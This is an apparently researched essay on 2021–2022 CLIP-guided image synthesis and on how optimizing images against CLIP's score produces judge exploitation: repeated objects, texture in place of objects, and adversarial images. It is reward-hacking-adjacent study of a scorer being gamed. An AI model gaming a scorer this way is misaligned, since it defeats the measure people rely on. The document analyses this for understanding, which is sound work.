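# Early CLIP-guided image synthesis as evidence of what happens when a vision-language judge is optimized against

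## CLIP as a judge of images, and why its early use resembles an experiment

CLIP-guided image synthesis makes an image from a written description using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP cannot produce images itself. OpenAI released it in January 2021, and over the next year and a half artists, programmers and researchers combined it with programs that can. They typed in a description (the prompt), had a computer change an image in many small steps to raise CLIP's score, and looked at the result. CLIP was the judge, meaning the model whose score the procedure raises.

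Early CLIP-guided images were often odd. In *A sloppy pizza-textured pile that's approximately 8 pizza thicknesses tall*, a post on her machine learning blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane gave the prompt "a giraffe in the Great British Bakeoff" to Big Sleep, a program in which CLIP steers the image generator BigGAN. The picture shows a brick building and trees at the back, heaps of giraffe-spotted dough about two stories high, and a muffin-shaped object with a very tall spotted neck in front. It contains traces of nearly everything in the prompt, including the spots, the neck, the baking and even the television show's outdoor setting, but it doesn't show a giraffe taking part in a baking contest.

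A person can tell by looking whether this picture satisfies her, but telling whether it satisfied CLIP requires CLIP's scores for the dough and for a proper picture of a giraffe at a baking contest, and the post gives neither. If the proper picture would have scored higher, then CLIP judged correctly, and either the search stopped too early or BigGAN could not produce the scene (giraffes are not among the roughly one thousand categories of its training images). If the dough would have scored as high or higher, the problem is with CLIP.

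### How CLIP scores a picture

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model built from two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both lists have the same number of entries, 512 in one of the first versions that OpenAI released, so one can treat them as arrows in the same space. The cosine of the angle between the arrows measures how closely their directions match. It equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths.

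In a simplified example with three numbers per embedding instead of 512, the text has the embedding (2, 1, 2), one image has (1, 2, 2) and another has (2, −2, 1). Each arrow has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. Multiplying the first image's numbers by the matching numbers for the text gives 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a cosine of 8/9, or about 0.89. For the second image, the products add up to 4 and the cosine is about 0.44. The cosine is the image's CLIP score for that text.

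The encoders have to learn to place pictures near their descriptions. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, searching for half a million different words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first tried to make a network predict the exact words that went with an image, found this slow, and turned to an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of texts, work out which text belongs to which image. With *N* pairs in the batch there are *N*² possible pairings, of which *N* are real. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers the others. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine between image *i* and text *j*, the quantity that training makes small (the contrastive loss) is

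$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the share of an image's weight, across all captions in the batch, that falls on its own caption. The right-hand fraction is the share of a caption's weight that falls on its own image. The loss is small when both shares are close to one for every pair. The temperature, τ, sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the weights. It started at 0.07, and training adjusted it but could not take it below 0.01. At 0.07, a caption with a cosine of 0.3 gets about four times the weight of a caption with a cosine of 0.2. At 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

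The loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every cosine in a batch leaves *L* unchanged. Training doesn't fix what a cosine of 0.3 or 0.6 means by itself, and the values for real material are low. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4 and never a negative one. A well-captioned photograph therefore has a cosine far below 1, which leaves a lot of room for higher scores.

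The size of the batch matters too. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The wrong captions were drawn at random, and most described something unrelated to the image. Detecting a giraffe is therefore usually enough to pick out the caption of a giraffe photograph. The task puts much less pressure on the encoders to represent which of two objects is red, and later tests found CLIP weak at this.

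### From comparing images to searching for them

The score works well on pictures that already exist. Hessel and colleagues used it to rate captions of photographs, multiplying the cosine by 2.5 to spread the values between 0 and 1. These ratings agreed with human ratings better than did ratings from older methods that need several human-written captions for comparison. They also tested CLIP on about 32,000 photographs, each with a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2 percent of the time.

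A search uses the same score to alter an image rather than to rank existing ones. Write *S*(*x*) for the score of an image *x*, *M*(*x*) for how well it really matches the prompt, and *e*(*x*) for the judge's error, so that *S* = *M* + *e*. Ranking twenty animal photographs by *S* gives roughly the same order as ranking them by *M*, provided that the error differs little between photographs. But when a procedure alters *x* to raise *S*, an increase in *e* helps as much as an equal increase in *M*. There are many ways to increase the error, because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while the embedding has only 512. A huge variety of images must therefore share nearly the same embedding, and most of them look unlike any photograph ever taken. Gradient ascent, the usual search method, computes which small change to all the adjustable numbers raises the score fastest,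 makes that change, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

In *CLIP*, the post announcing the model, OpenAI argued that vision models often "cheat" on benchmarks because their developers train them for the benchmark, and that CLIP could not cheat in this way because it had no such training. As evidence, OpenAI reported that fitting a classifier to CLIP's features for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, raised accuracy there by almost 10 percent but brought no average gain on seven other datasets. The argument is a good one when CLIP is the model being tested. In image synthesis, however, CLIP did the scoring, and pictures were optimized to raise its score. By OpenAI's own reasoning, one should expect the score to become a less informative measure of the picture under that optimization.

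*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) presents a method that makes drawings out of curves and also uses CLIP "as a judge". Frans, Soros and Witkowski describe a classic pitfall in which an image may match the CLIP objective very closely and still look messy and ugly to a human.

Judge exploitation means raising the judge's score in ways that do not improve what people use the score to measure. The term does not imply intention. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company that compared generated images with human drawings, joked that its generator had been "colluding with the judge", but the generator had no aims and the search only followed a gradient. People also tend to use the term too broadly, since a judge can fail in three different ways and not all of them are exploitation.

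CLIP can give a high score to an image in which a person would recognize nothing, because the image's embedding lies close to that of the text. Such an image is called an adversarial image. Frans and colleagues produced adversarial drawings by leaving out the random shifts and crops (augmentations) that they normally apply to a drawing before CLIP scores it.

A judge can also fail to distinguish a right image from a wrong one and give both about the same score. Counting is a likely example, since OpenAI reported that CLIP did only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture. Suppose the prompt asks for three sheep and the image has five. If the score hardly changes with the number of sheep, it can't guide the search from five to three, and the generator, the starting point and chance determine how many appear. Strictly speaking, this is not exploitation, because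 the two extra sheep did not raise the score.

The worst case is a judge that scores a legible but wrong image above the right one. More searching then makes the result worse, and a search that starts at the correct picture will move away from it. A possible example is the toaster in AI Weirdness' *Generating images from an internet grab bag*, whose corners have the texture of toast. Perhaps toast brings an image closer to the text "a toaster" than plain metal does, but the picture alone cannot confirm this.

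In the same post, Shane got brick-like texture and three bluish rectangles for the prompt "a car driving down a desert road in monument valley". When she added "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper", she got a convincing aerial view of a red desert, with lumps for cars. The poor picture therefore can't be explained by the generator being unable to draw the better landscape. Shane concludes that the system scored the poor picture higher on the plain prompt, but this does not follow, because the good landscape might have scored higher on that prompt too and the search may never have reached it. Testing her conclusion would require scoring both pictures against the plain prompt.

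### From CLIP's release to the models of 2022

According to OpenAI's *Model Card*, the company developed CLIP to study robustness and the classification of images without task-specific training, not for general deployment. OpenAI did not offer it as a tool for making art. On 5 January 2021, the day it released CLIP, OpenAI also presented DALL-E, a model that generates images directly from text, but did not release it. CLIP was therefore the model available to people who wanted to make images from text.

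According to *Alien Dreams*, ML Berkeley's history of the scene from the same year, people posting on Twitter under names such as advadnoun (Ryan Murdock) and quasimondo took a day to find that CLIP could steer existing image generators. One of the earliest tools was Murdock's Deep Daze, which joined CLIP to SIREN, a small network that stores a single picture by giving a color for each position. SIREN has no built-in knowledge of what pictures look like. Big Sleep followed within weeks and replaced SIREN with BigGAN, which had learned from labeled photographs.

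Around April 2021, Murdock and Katherine Crowson turned to a newer generator, VQGAN. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that Murdock had developed a very similar technique at the same time. VQGAN with CLIP became the popular combination, and by the paper's count, people had used it more than 10 million times on commercial websites alone. The new generator also changed how the pictures looked. ML Berkeley describes the images from Big Sleep as painted and those from VQGAN as closer to sculpture, and compares the switch to gaining a whole new artist.

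In 2022 DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion made most of this obsolete. These models learn from captioned images to produce a picture for a given text, and in ordinary use they do not adjust the picture to raise a judge's score. CLIP remained in use, for example as the text encoder that processes Stable Diffusion's prompts, but it had largely stopped serving as a judge to optimize against. The evidence of what such optimization does comes mainly from the preceding eighteen months.

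### Variation that nobody planned

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside a researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. For example, Scotland introduced a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 and England did not, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths in the two countries. Such a comparison is informative as long as the groups are otherwise similar. Some methodologists reserve the term for cases where people were exposed as if at random.

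The CLIP images loosely fit the broad definition but don't meet the strict one. The target stayed roughly fixed, since each procedure raised CLIP's score for a prompt, but people changed almost everything else. By August 2021 the blogger ljvmiranda921, in *List of VQGAN+CLIP Implementations*, had counted ten versions of VQGAN with CLIP and three programs with other generators, and named CLIP as their common denominator. PyTTI-Tools' *A brief history of PyTTI*, which gives the background to one such program, traces many variants to Crowson's notebook. People made images from BigGAN, VQGAN, curves and bare pixels, with different augmentations and search methods.

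If an artifact disappears when someone replaces the generator, the generator probably contributed to it. If it survives with VQGAN, BigGAN and drawn curves alike, the cause is probably something these pipelines share. That could be CLIP, but it could also be gradient ascent or the random crops that the pipelines often use. Crowson's and Frans's methods both show CLIP many altered copies of the image, and a picture that has to score well in every crop may repeat its subject for that reason alone. An artifact that survives a change of generator is therefore evidence that CLIP is responsible, but doesn't prove it.

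Nobody controlled the other variables, of which the prompt is the most obvious. In AI Weirdness' *The art of asking nicely*, VQGAN with CLIP was given "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" and produced sheep that Shane described as "embedded like weird molars" in the ground. With the wallpaper phrase added, the same method produced a realistic, dramatically lit landscape with no recognizable sheep. Changing the wording can thus alter a picture about as much as changing the generator, so a comparison of Shane's giraffe from Big Sleep with her sheep from VQGAN mixes the effects of both.

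The image also depends on chance and on when the run stops. Frans and colleagues start from random curves and apply random augmentations, so two runs with the same prompt can produce different drawings. When Shane asked Big Sleep for Spiderman delivering pizza, the image went from something like an emu to colored chaos, then to a crude figure with a slice, and finally to blank white.

The judge also changed over this period. OpenAI released two versions of CLIP in January 2021, two more in March, two in July and larger ones in 2022. In one of his posts about VQGAN, Murdock mentions a version from March, which was not yet available when he released Big Sleep. In that case, both the generator and the judge changed, so we cannot tell from the pictures which change caused the difference between them.

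Selection is the hardest thing to correct for. Frans and colleagues state that, outside their one comparison of methods, they picked examples that best convey the behavior under discussion. Many users of VQGAN-CLIP stopped a run halfway, removed artifacts by hand and let it continue. Artists post beautiful images and a humor blog posts funny ones, so the surviving images are a poor guide to how often anything went wrong. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images matched twelve prompts. Their method produced a single image for each prompt and averaged 4.6 out of 5, while rival systems scored between 2.3 and 3.3 with the best of five attempts. But Crowson and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, and the examples they print ask mostly for a style or a single scene, such as a waterfall in colored pencil or an astronaut in the manner of van Gogh. Few of them require several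 objects to stand in a particular relation, as the failed giraffe prompt did.

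## How the 2021–2022 pipelines worked

The early CLIP-guided programs all work in roughly the same way. A program encodes the prompt once, then repeats a loop in which it produces an image, gives CLIP several distorted copies, computes how to raise their scores and makes a small adjustment.

```
u ← text_encoder(prompt)
z ← starting values
repeat for a fixed number of steps:
    x ← generator(z)                       # produce an image
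    x_1, ..., x_D ← augment(x)             # make D distorted copies
    v_i ← image_encoder(x_i) for each i    # embed each copy
    L ← average distance from u to v_i     # low when scores are high
    g ← gradient of L with respect to z
    z ← z − step(g)                        # adjust z to lower L
output generator(z)
```

Depending on the program, the adjustable numbers *z* can be a grid of vectors, the positions and colors of curves, or the weights of a small network. CLIP stays fixed throughout.

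The prompt affects the search only through *u*, which the text encoder computes before the search starts. If the encoder gave two different sentences the same embedding, the search would have the same target for both, whatever generator or step size the user chose.

The gradient passes through CLIP first and then through the generator. With *x* for the image and *v* for its embedding, the chain rule gives

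$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}$$

The first two factors depend on the judge. They give the direction in which the embedding should move and the pixel changes that would move it there. The third depends on the generator and describes how the pixels respond to each adjustable number. If the search adjusts the pixels directly, the third factor disappears, and any pixel change that raises the score can go into the image. With any other generator, the search can make only the changes that the generator can produce. The generator then acts as an image prior, which limits the images the search can reach but contains no information about the prompt, so CLIP alone matches the picture to the words.

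Because the generator is a separate part of the loop, people could swap it quickly. ML Berkeley describes the VQGAN method as mostly identical to Big Sleep apart from the generator. It also reports that Ryan Murdock was posting pictures made with a component of DALL-E less than eight hours after OpenAI released that component.

The loop doesn't check whether the picture is good enough, so if a fitting picture appears after 150 steps of a 500-step run, the search keeps altering it for another 350. *Upload generate.py*, a copy of a widely used VQGAN script that others adapted from Katherine Crowson's, offers an optional limit. A user can set a distance for a prompt, and any copy of the image closer to the prompt than that no longer contributes to the gradient. The default is minus infinity, so an ordinary run keeps optimizing the score until its last step.

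A run can use several prompts. The program computes a distance for each one and combines the distances, and a negative weight makes it steer the image away from that prompt. In CLIPDraw, Frans and colleagues give unwanted phrases a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the main prompt.

### VQGAN with CLIP

VQGAN learned to compress photographs and rebuild them. Its encoder turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, each summarizing a small patch. The model then replaces every vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors learned during training, and a decoder turns the resulting grid back into an image. In the version that *Upload generate.py* loads by default, the codebook has 16,384 entries and each grid position covers 16 by 16 pixels. A 512-by-512-pixel image therefore has a 32-by-32 grid, or 1,024 positions.

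In CLIP-guided synthesis, the grid of vectors is *z*. Crowson and colleagues start from random pixels when they want a new picture and from an existing picture when they want to edit one. At each step the program looks up the codebook entry *c*ₖ nearest to the vector in row *i* and column *j*:

$$q(z_{ij})=\underset{c_k}{\arg\min}\,\lVert z_{ij}-c_k\rVert$$

The lookup blocks the gradient because a tiny change to a vector almost always leaves the same codebook entry nearest, so the image stays the same and the derivative is zero. The script therefore uses a straight-through estimator. The decoder receives the codebook entries, but during backpropagation the script passes the gradient to the original vectors as if the lookup had not happened.

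Suppose a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, and a grid position holds the value 0.3. The decoder receives 0, the nearer entry. If the gradient points toward a higher value, the search moves the stored number to 0.4 and then to 0.5, but the picture stays the same. Once the number passes 0.5, the decoder receives 1. Patches therefore change in jumps, and the gradient is only an approximation.

#### The loss

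The score so far has been the cosine between two embeddings. Crowson and colleagues use a related quantity, the squared spherical distance. The script first scales both embeddings to length 1 and then computes

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}2\left[\arcsin\frac{\lVert u-v_i\rVert}{2}\right]^2=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\theta_i^2}{2}$$

where θᵢ is the angle, in radians, between the text and the *i*-th copy of the image. The two forms are equal because the tips of two arrows of length 1 are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The two example images from the introduction, with cosines of 8/9 and 4/9, have angles of 0.48 and 1.11 radians and losses of about 0.11 and 0.62.

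For a single copy, this loss ranks images exactly as the CLIP score does. With several copies, it puts somewhat more pressure than a cosine loss on the copies that match the text badly. The spherical loss pulls on each copy's angle in proportion to θ, whereas a cosine loss pulls in proportion to sin θ. If one copy has a cosine of 0.1 with the text and another has 0.5, the spherical loss pulls about 40 percent harder on the worse copy, and the cosine loss only about 15 percent harder. If the copies are crops from different parts of the picture, this favors pictures that resemble the prompt everywhere.

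#### Augmentation

Crowson and colleagues found the gradient from a single image noisy. They therefore took many random crops of the picture, applied random flips, shifts, rotations, and changes of perspective and color, and added noise to the crops. Most of what a picture depicts survives these distortions, so averaging the gradient over the copies removes much of the gradient's noise and keeps the useful part.

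They note that a crop might cut out an important object but say this causes no problems in practice. They report no measurement of this, and viewers could easily mistake the repeated subjects that crops may encourage for a quirk of style.

How much this matters depends on the version of the program. *Upload generate.py* offers five ways of making the copies. The original method cuts out squares of random size, from 224 pixels a side (the size of CLIP's input) up to the full height or width of the picture. On a 512-by-512-pixel picture, the smallest squares cover 19 percent of the area and the average square covers 54 percent. The default method shrinks the whole picture to 224 by 224 pixels without cropping, makes 32 copies, and then tilts them, shifts their colors, usually erases a rectangle and adds noise.

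Two people who used "VQGAN+CLIP" could therefore have run rather different searches. The original method required many separate parts of the frame to resemble the prompt, while the default method included nearly the whole picture in every copy. Crops are a plausible cause of repeated objects with the original method but hardly with the default, so one would need to know which method produced a picture before attributing its repeated objects to crops.

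#### The penalty on latent size

Even with augmentation, Crowson and colleagues got patches of unwanted texture. They added a penalty on the size of the numbers in the grid:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^2$$

Here *N* is the count of numbers in the grid and α sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to *z*ᵢ is 2α*z*ᵢ/*N*, so the penalty pulls every number toward zero, and pulls harder on larger numbers. The vector can stay large where CLIP's gradient pushes steadily in some direction, but it shrinks where the gradient is weak, and the lookup then selects an entry near zero. Crowson and colleagues reduce the penalty by 0.005 over a run.

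The penalty is a crude image prior. It measures the size of the numbers, not whether the picture looks like a photograph, so it can smooth an area that hardly affects the score but does little to remove a texture that raises it.

#### Optimizer and running time

For the pictures in their paper, Crowson and colleagues ran 400 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.15. Adam is a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each number's gradient and of the gradient's size, with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, and divides the first by the second. A number whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, even if the gradient is small, so the search does not necessarily slow down when further changes barely raise the score.

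A run took about 230 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, and nearly 16 minutes on a K80, the card available with a free Google Colab account. The script's defaults are similar, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 500 steps.

#### What VQGAN makes easy and hard

The full VQGAN system has a second part, a transformer that learns to predict each code from the codes before it. Schölzel (2022), in *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis*, explains that the codes summarize local patches, while the transformer learns the composition of the whole image. ML Berkeley attributes VQGAN's strength to combining local and global processing.

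The CLIP-guided loop used only the local part of VQGAN, its compression model. When *Upload generate.py* loads a VQGAN file that includes a transformer, it extracts the compression model and ignores the rest. The optimization steps Schölzel lists do not involve the transformer either. Pictures from VQGAN with CLIP therefore benefited from VQGAN's codebook and decoder but not from what the system had learned about composition.

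The search can put any of 16,384 codebook entries at each of 1,024 positions, which gives about 10⁴³¹⁵ grids. Almost none of them correspond to a sensible photograph. The decoder blends neighboring patches and makes surfaces look convincing, so fur, brick or pizza is easy to produce anywhere in the frame. A single giraffe with one head and four legs is much harder, because hundreds of codes have to be consistent over a long distance, and only CLIP's gradient can make them so.

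### CLIPDraw

CLIPDraw replaces the trained generator with a set of strokes. Each stroke is a Bézier curve, a smooth line whose shape depends on a few control points. With three control points *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂, the curve is

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)P_1+t^2P_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

A Bézier curve with three control points starts at *P*₀, ends at *P*₂ and bends toward *P*₁. Frans and colleagues use three to five control points per curve, and give each curve a thickness and values for red, green, blue and opacity. A drawing begins as random curves on a white background. The search can change the position, color and thickness of the curves, but not their number.

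CLIP accepts images only as pixels, so the program has to turn the curves into pixels and still be able to compute a gradient. It uses a differentiable renderer, which makes the color at the edge of a stroke vary smoothly with the stroke's position. The program can then compute how moving a control point slightly would change the pixels and therefore the score. A renderer that only decided whether each pixel lies inside a stroke would not allow this, because a slight movement of the stroke would leave most pixels unchanged and switch a few abruptly.

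Before CLIP scores a drawing, CLIPDraw copies it, randomly changes the perspective of each copy, and then crops and resizes each one. The loss is the negative sum of the copies' cosine similarities to the prompt. Crowson and colleagues used augmentation mainly to steady the gradient, while Frans and colleagues used it in CLIPDraw so that people could still recognize the drawing when it was distorted. Frans and colleagues say the details of the augmentation were not their focus and that a more robust choice may exist.

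The comparison of methods used 256 curves, 250 steps and eight copies. The number of curves sets how much detail a drawing can hold. Each curve has between 11 and 15 adjustable numbers, so a drawing of 256 curves has roughly 2,800 to 3,800, a small fraction of the number in an image made directly of pixels.

How the parameters affect the picture matters more than how few there are. Each stroke has one color and one thickness, and moving it changes a whole line of pixels at once. The search therefore can't produce a faint pattern that varies from pixel to pixel, which a search over pixels directly can easily make. Fine texture generally takes many strokes, so the search has to work mostly with outlines and patches of color. More strokes weaken this restriction.

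Curves also lack a trained generator's bias toward particular kinds of subject, so they can form a cartoon, a diagram or an object that nobody has photographed as easily as a dog. But they have no bias toward whole objects either. An eye can go anywhere on the page, and adding a second takes only a few more strokes. If CLIPDraw's drawings and VQGAN's pictures both contain scattered parts, VQGAN's local codes cannot be the explanation, because the curves have no such codes.

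### Deep Daze and Big Sleep

In the two earliest tools, Murdock used generators with opposite strengths. In Deep Daze, the search adjusts the weights of the SIREN network, so in this case *z* is the generator itself. Every weight affects the color at every point, and changing one part of the picture tends to disturb the rest. Whatever the picture shows comes from CLIP's gradient and the user's choice of starting image. (Mario Klingemann, the artist known as quasimondo, introduced the trick of first training the network to reproduce an existing picture.)

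The packaged version of Deep Daze makes a picture 512 pixels wide with a network of 16 layers. By default, each step uses 16 random crops, in four groups of four, and a full run has 20 rounds of 1,050 steps. The crops are between 10 and 100 percent of the picture's width. The smallest crops, which are enlarged before CLIP receives them, cover 1 percent of the picture's area, too little to contain a scene but enough for a texture or a detail such as an eye. An optional setting raises the lower limit to 75 percent during the run, so the later steps use mostly large crops.

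Big Sleep uses BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet and takes two inputs. One is a vector of random noise that varies the image's details, and the other normally selects one of 1,000 categories, such as a breed of dog. Big Sleep freezes BigGAN's weights and adjusts both inputs. Because it can set the category vector to intermediate values, it can mix several categories and produce things that belong to none of them.

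BigGAN makes ordinary pictures of ImageNet subjects easy to produce because it has learned what a whole dog looks like, not only what fur looks like. Subjects outside ImageNet's categories are harder because the search has to approximate them by mixing those categories. Scenes with several separate objects are also hard because each category in the training data mostly represents one kind of thing.

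When categories are mixed, the search often pushes the inputs into regions where BigGAN produces noise, much as the Spiderman picture in the introduction ended in blank white. Users of the packaged version can restrict the mix to, say, 15 categories, which makes runs more stable but reduces the range of pictures. They can also save the picture with the highest CLIP score instead of the last one. This protects against a late collapse, but it selects the picture using the same model that guided the search.

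### FuseDream

By the end of 2021, researchers were also trying to fix the CLIP-guided loop. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) kept BigGAN but changed the score, the starting point and the space of possible images.

Their score, AugCLIP, is the average CLIP score over random changes to an image:

$$S_{\text{aug}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[S(x')\right]$$

Here π is the distribution of changed copies *x*′, with random changes of color, position and size and with random pieces removed. Crowson's and Frans's programs already averaged over distorted copies in much the same way. Liu and colleagues add an explicit argument for doing so. A small change to the picture that misleadingly raises the score has to raise it on most of the distorted copies at once, which is harder than raising it on a single image.

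The bigger change is to the starting point. FuseDream generates 10,000 random BigGAN inputs, scores the resulting pictures with AugCLIP and keeps the best few, usually five or ten. It then searches over weighted mixtures of these inputs:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i z_i$$

The weights *w*ᵢ all start at 1/*k*, and the search adjusts both the weights and the inputs *z*ᵢ. In principle, a search over a single input could reach every picture that this one can. But changing one weight moves the mixture a long way in a useful direction, which helps the search escape points where every small change lowers the score. The search runs for 1,000 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.005, and the whole procedure takes about three minutes on a fast graphics card.

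FuseDream's improved start also means more optimization against CLIP. Picking the best ten of 10,000 pictures already selects strongly for a high score, and gradient ascent then raises the score further. If FuseDream's pictures look better than Big Sleep's, that does not show that its search optimized less against CLIP.

#### Foreground and background

BigGAN does poorly on unusual combinations of objects and tends to repeat patterns in its training pictures, such as putting the subject in the center. A second version of FuseDream therefore generates two pictures and pastes one onto the other. It shrinks the foreground picture to 65 or 50 percent of its size and places it in one of nine positions. It runs a separate search for each of the 18 layouts and keeps the result with the highest AugCLIP score.

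To avoid a visible seam, Liu and colleagues also compare the foreground with the area of background that it covers, using LPIPS, a measure that approximates how similar two images look to people. Call this difference ℓ. With ε as the step size, each step is

$$z\leftarrow z-\varepsilon\left(\nabla\ell-\lambda\nabla S_{\text{aug}}\right),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta+\frac{\langle\nabla\ell,\nabla S_{\text{aug}}\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S_{\text{aug}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

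where β is normally 1. The rule lowers ℓ only in ways that do not hold back the score. For small steps, multiplying it out shows that AugCLIP rises by at least εβ‖∇*S*ₐᵤ𝓰‖². With β at 1, that is at least as much as plain gradient ascent with the same step size would gain. (Liu and colleagues then pass the direction through Adam, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice.) The seam gets attention, but CLIP's score has priority.

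Composition makes it much easier to fit two separate objects into one picture, but it doesn't specify which object belongs where. The program chooses among layouts by scoring each combined picture against the whole prompt. For "an elephant on top of a roof", the picture can now include both an elephant and a roof generated by BigGAN, but whether the elephant ends up on top still depends on how well CLIP distinguishes that arrangement from others.

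### The settings side by side

The programs also use different versions of CLIP. According to Schölzel, the best-known form of VQGAN with CLIP uses ViT-B/32, which divides an input of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Deep Daze and Big Sleep came out when OpenAI had released only ViT-B/32 and RN50, which has a different kind of image encoder. CLIPDraw's embeddings have 512 numbers. Of the versions available in June 2021, ViT-B/32 and RN101 produce embeddings of that length.

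| Program | Generator, and what the search adjusts | Augmentation | Optimizer | CLIP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Daze | SIREN: the network's weights | Random crops, 10–100% of the width | Gradient descent, learning rate 0.00001, up to 21,000 steps | ViT-B/32 or RN50 at release |
| Big Sleep | BigGAN: noise and category vectors | Random crops | Adam | ViT-B/32 or RN50 at release; later a larger option |
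| VQGAN+CLIP (2022 paper) | VQGAN: grid of vectors | Random crops, flips, affine and perspective changes, color changes, noise | Adam, learning rate 0.15, 400 steps | Not named |
| VQGAN+CLIP (script defaults) | VQGAN: grid of vectors | 32 copies of the whole image with affine and perspective changes, color changes, erased rectangles, noise | Adam, learning rate 0.1, 500 steps | ViT-B/32 |
| CLIPDraw | 256 Bézier curves: control points, thickness, color and opacity | 8 copies with perspective changes and random crops | Gradient descent, 250 steps | ViT-B/32 or RN101 |
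| FuseDream | BigGAN: mixtures of the best inputs out of 10,000 | Random changes of color, position and size; removed pieces | Adam, learning rate 0.005, 1,000 steps | Not named |

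## What users and authors saw in the images

People who made CLIP-guided pictures in 2021 kept describing the same few oddities. The pictures repeated an object, showed its parts without joining them, replaced it with its texture, merged it with something else, failed to show how it related to other things in the prompt, or combined several meanings of a word. These categories overlap. Shane's giraffe picture fits at least three, since it scatters parts of a giraffe, covers dough with giraffe spots, and shows no connection between the animal and the contest.

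Most of the descriptions concern single pictures in papers and blog posts, but Liu and Chilton (2021) evaluated 5,493 pictures from VQGAN with CLIP in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They combined subjects such as "love", "cat" and "ocean" with styles such as Cubism, and paid people with a background in art or design to judge the results. The paper describes the failures Liu and Chilton noticed but doesn't count them.

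### Repetition and fragments

CLIPDraw drew an ocean with many sailboats when given the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat". Frans and colleagues reran it from the same random curves with a penalty for similarity to "many sailboats", and it drew a single boat in the center. CLIP's scores therefore seem to depend somewhat on whether there is one boat or several, yet the original prompt did not keep the search from adding more. The pair is weak evidence because Frans and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and they report that negative prompts often had hardly any effect. Any change to the score also sends the search along a different path, so a penalty on an unrelated phrase might have removed the extra boats too.

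Liu and Chilton saw repetition in VQGAN images in the style of the High Renaissance. Muscular body parts spread across the frame until bulbous, connected limbs filled it. They blame the convolutional parts of the system, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. VQGAN's decoder works this way, but CLIPDraw, which has no such generator, also repeated its sailboats. The random crops are another possible cause, since each crop has to match the prompt. Crowson and colleagues also mention "unwanted duplicative generations" among the defects they tried to reduce.

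Whether a repetition counts as an artifact depends on the prompt. For "Self", CLIPDraw drew a body with several heads, which Frans and colleagues connect with the idea that a person may have several outward personalities. The prompt is vague enough to allow that reading. But a process that turns one sailboat into many could also turn one head into several, and we can't tell from the drawing which explanation is right.

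Sotala (2021) posted a long series of pictures in *Experimentation with AI-generated images (VQGAN+CLIP)*, and a commenter suggested why subjects were repeated within a picture. For the prompt "Mickey Mouse", a grid of a dozen Mickeys might match the text better than a single well-drawn one, because it contains more of what the text describes and is further from unrelated things such as a dog or the Empire State Building. The commenter doubted that a larger model of the same type would solve the problem, because a dozen Mickeys might still score higher than one however precisely the model learned Mickey's appearance. The generator would therefore have to make the picture coherent.

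This was a guess with no scores to support it, and the part about unrelated things fits CLIP's training better than the search. During training, CLIP has to separate each image from thousands of wrong captions. An ordinary run uses only the prompt, so moving away from the text "dog" does not in itself raise the score. The rest of the idea is easy to test without a generator or a search, by scoring a picture of Mickey and a tiled copy of it against the same text.

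In other pictures, the parts of an object are present but don't form the object. In an AI Weirdness post about furniture, Shane asked VQGAN with CLIP for "a chair made of beetle kill pine", the wood of trees that bark beetles have killed. She got a layered, roughly chair-sized shape with a confusing set of legs and only one arm, and nobody could have sat on it.

### Texture in place of objects

Shane kept trying to get a proper chair but mostly got more wood. Beetle-killed pine often has blue-gray streaks from a fungus, so she added "blue spalted" to the prompt. The result was a stump-like mass that filled the frame, with something like a squashed folding chair on a ledge. Prompts for white rooms and empty backgrounds still produced wood everywhere. When she asked for a chair in a forest clearing, the picture after 50 steps showed only a glossy wooden surface. By step 450 it had a wooden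 floor, a vague forest and a chair merged with a coffee table. Shane suspects that every run begins as solid wood and that the search then has to carve the scene out of it.

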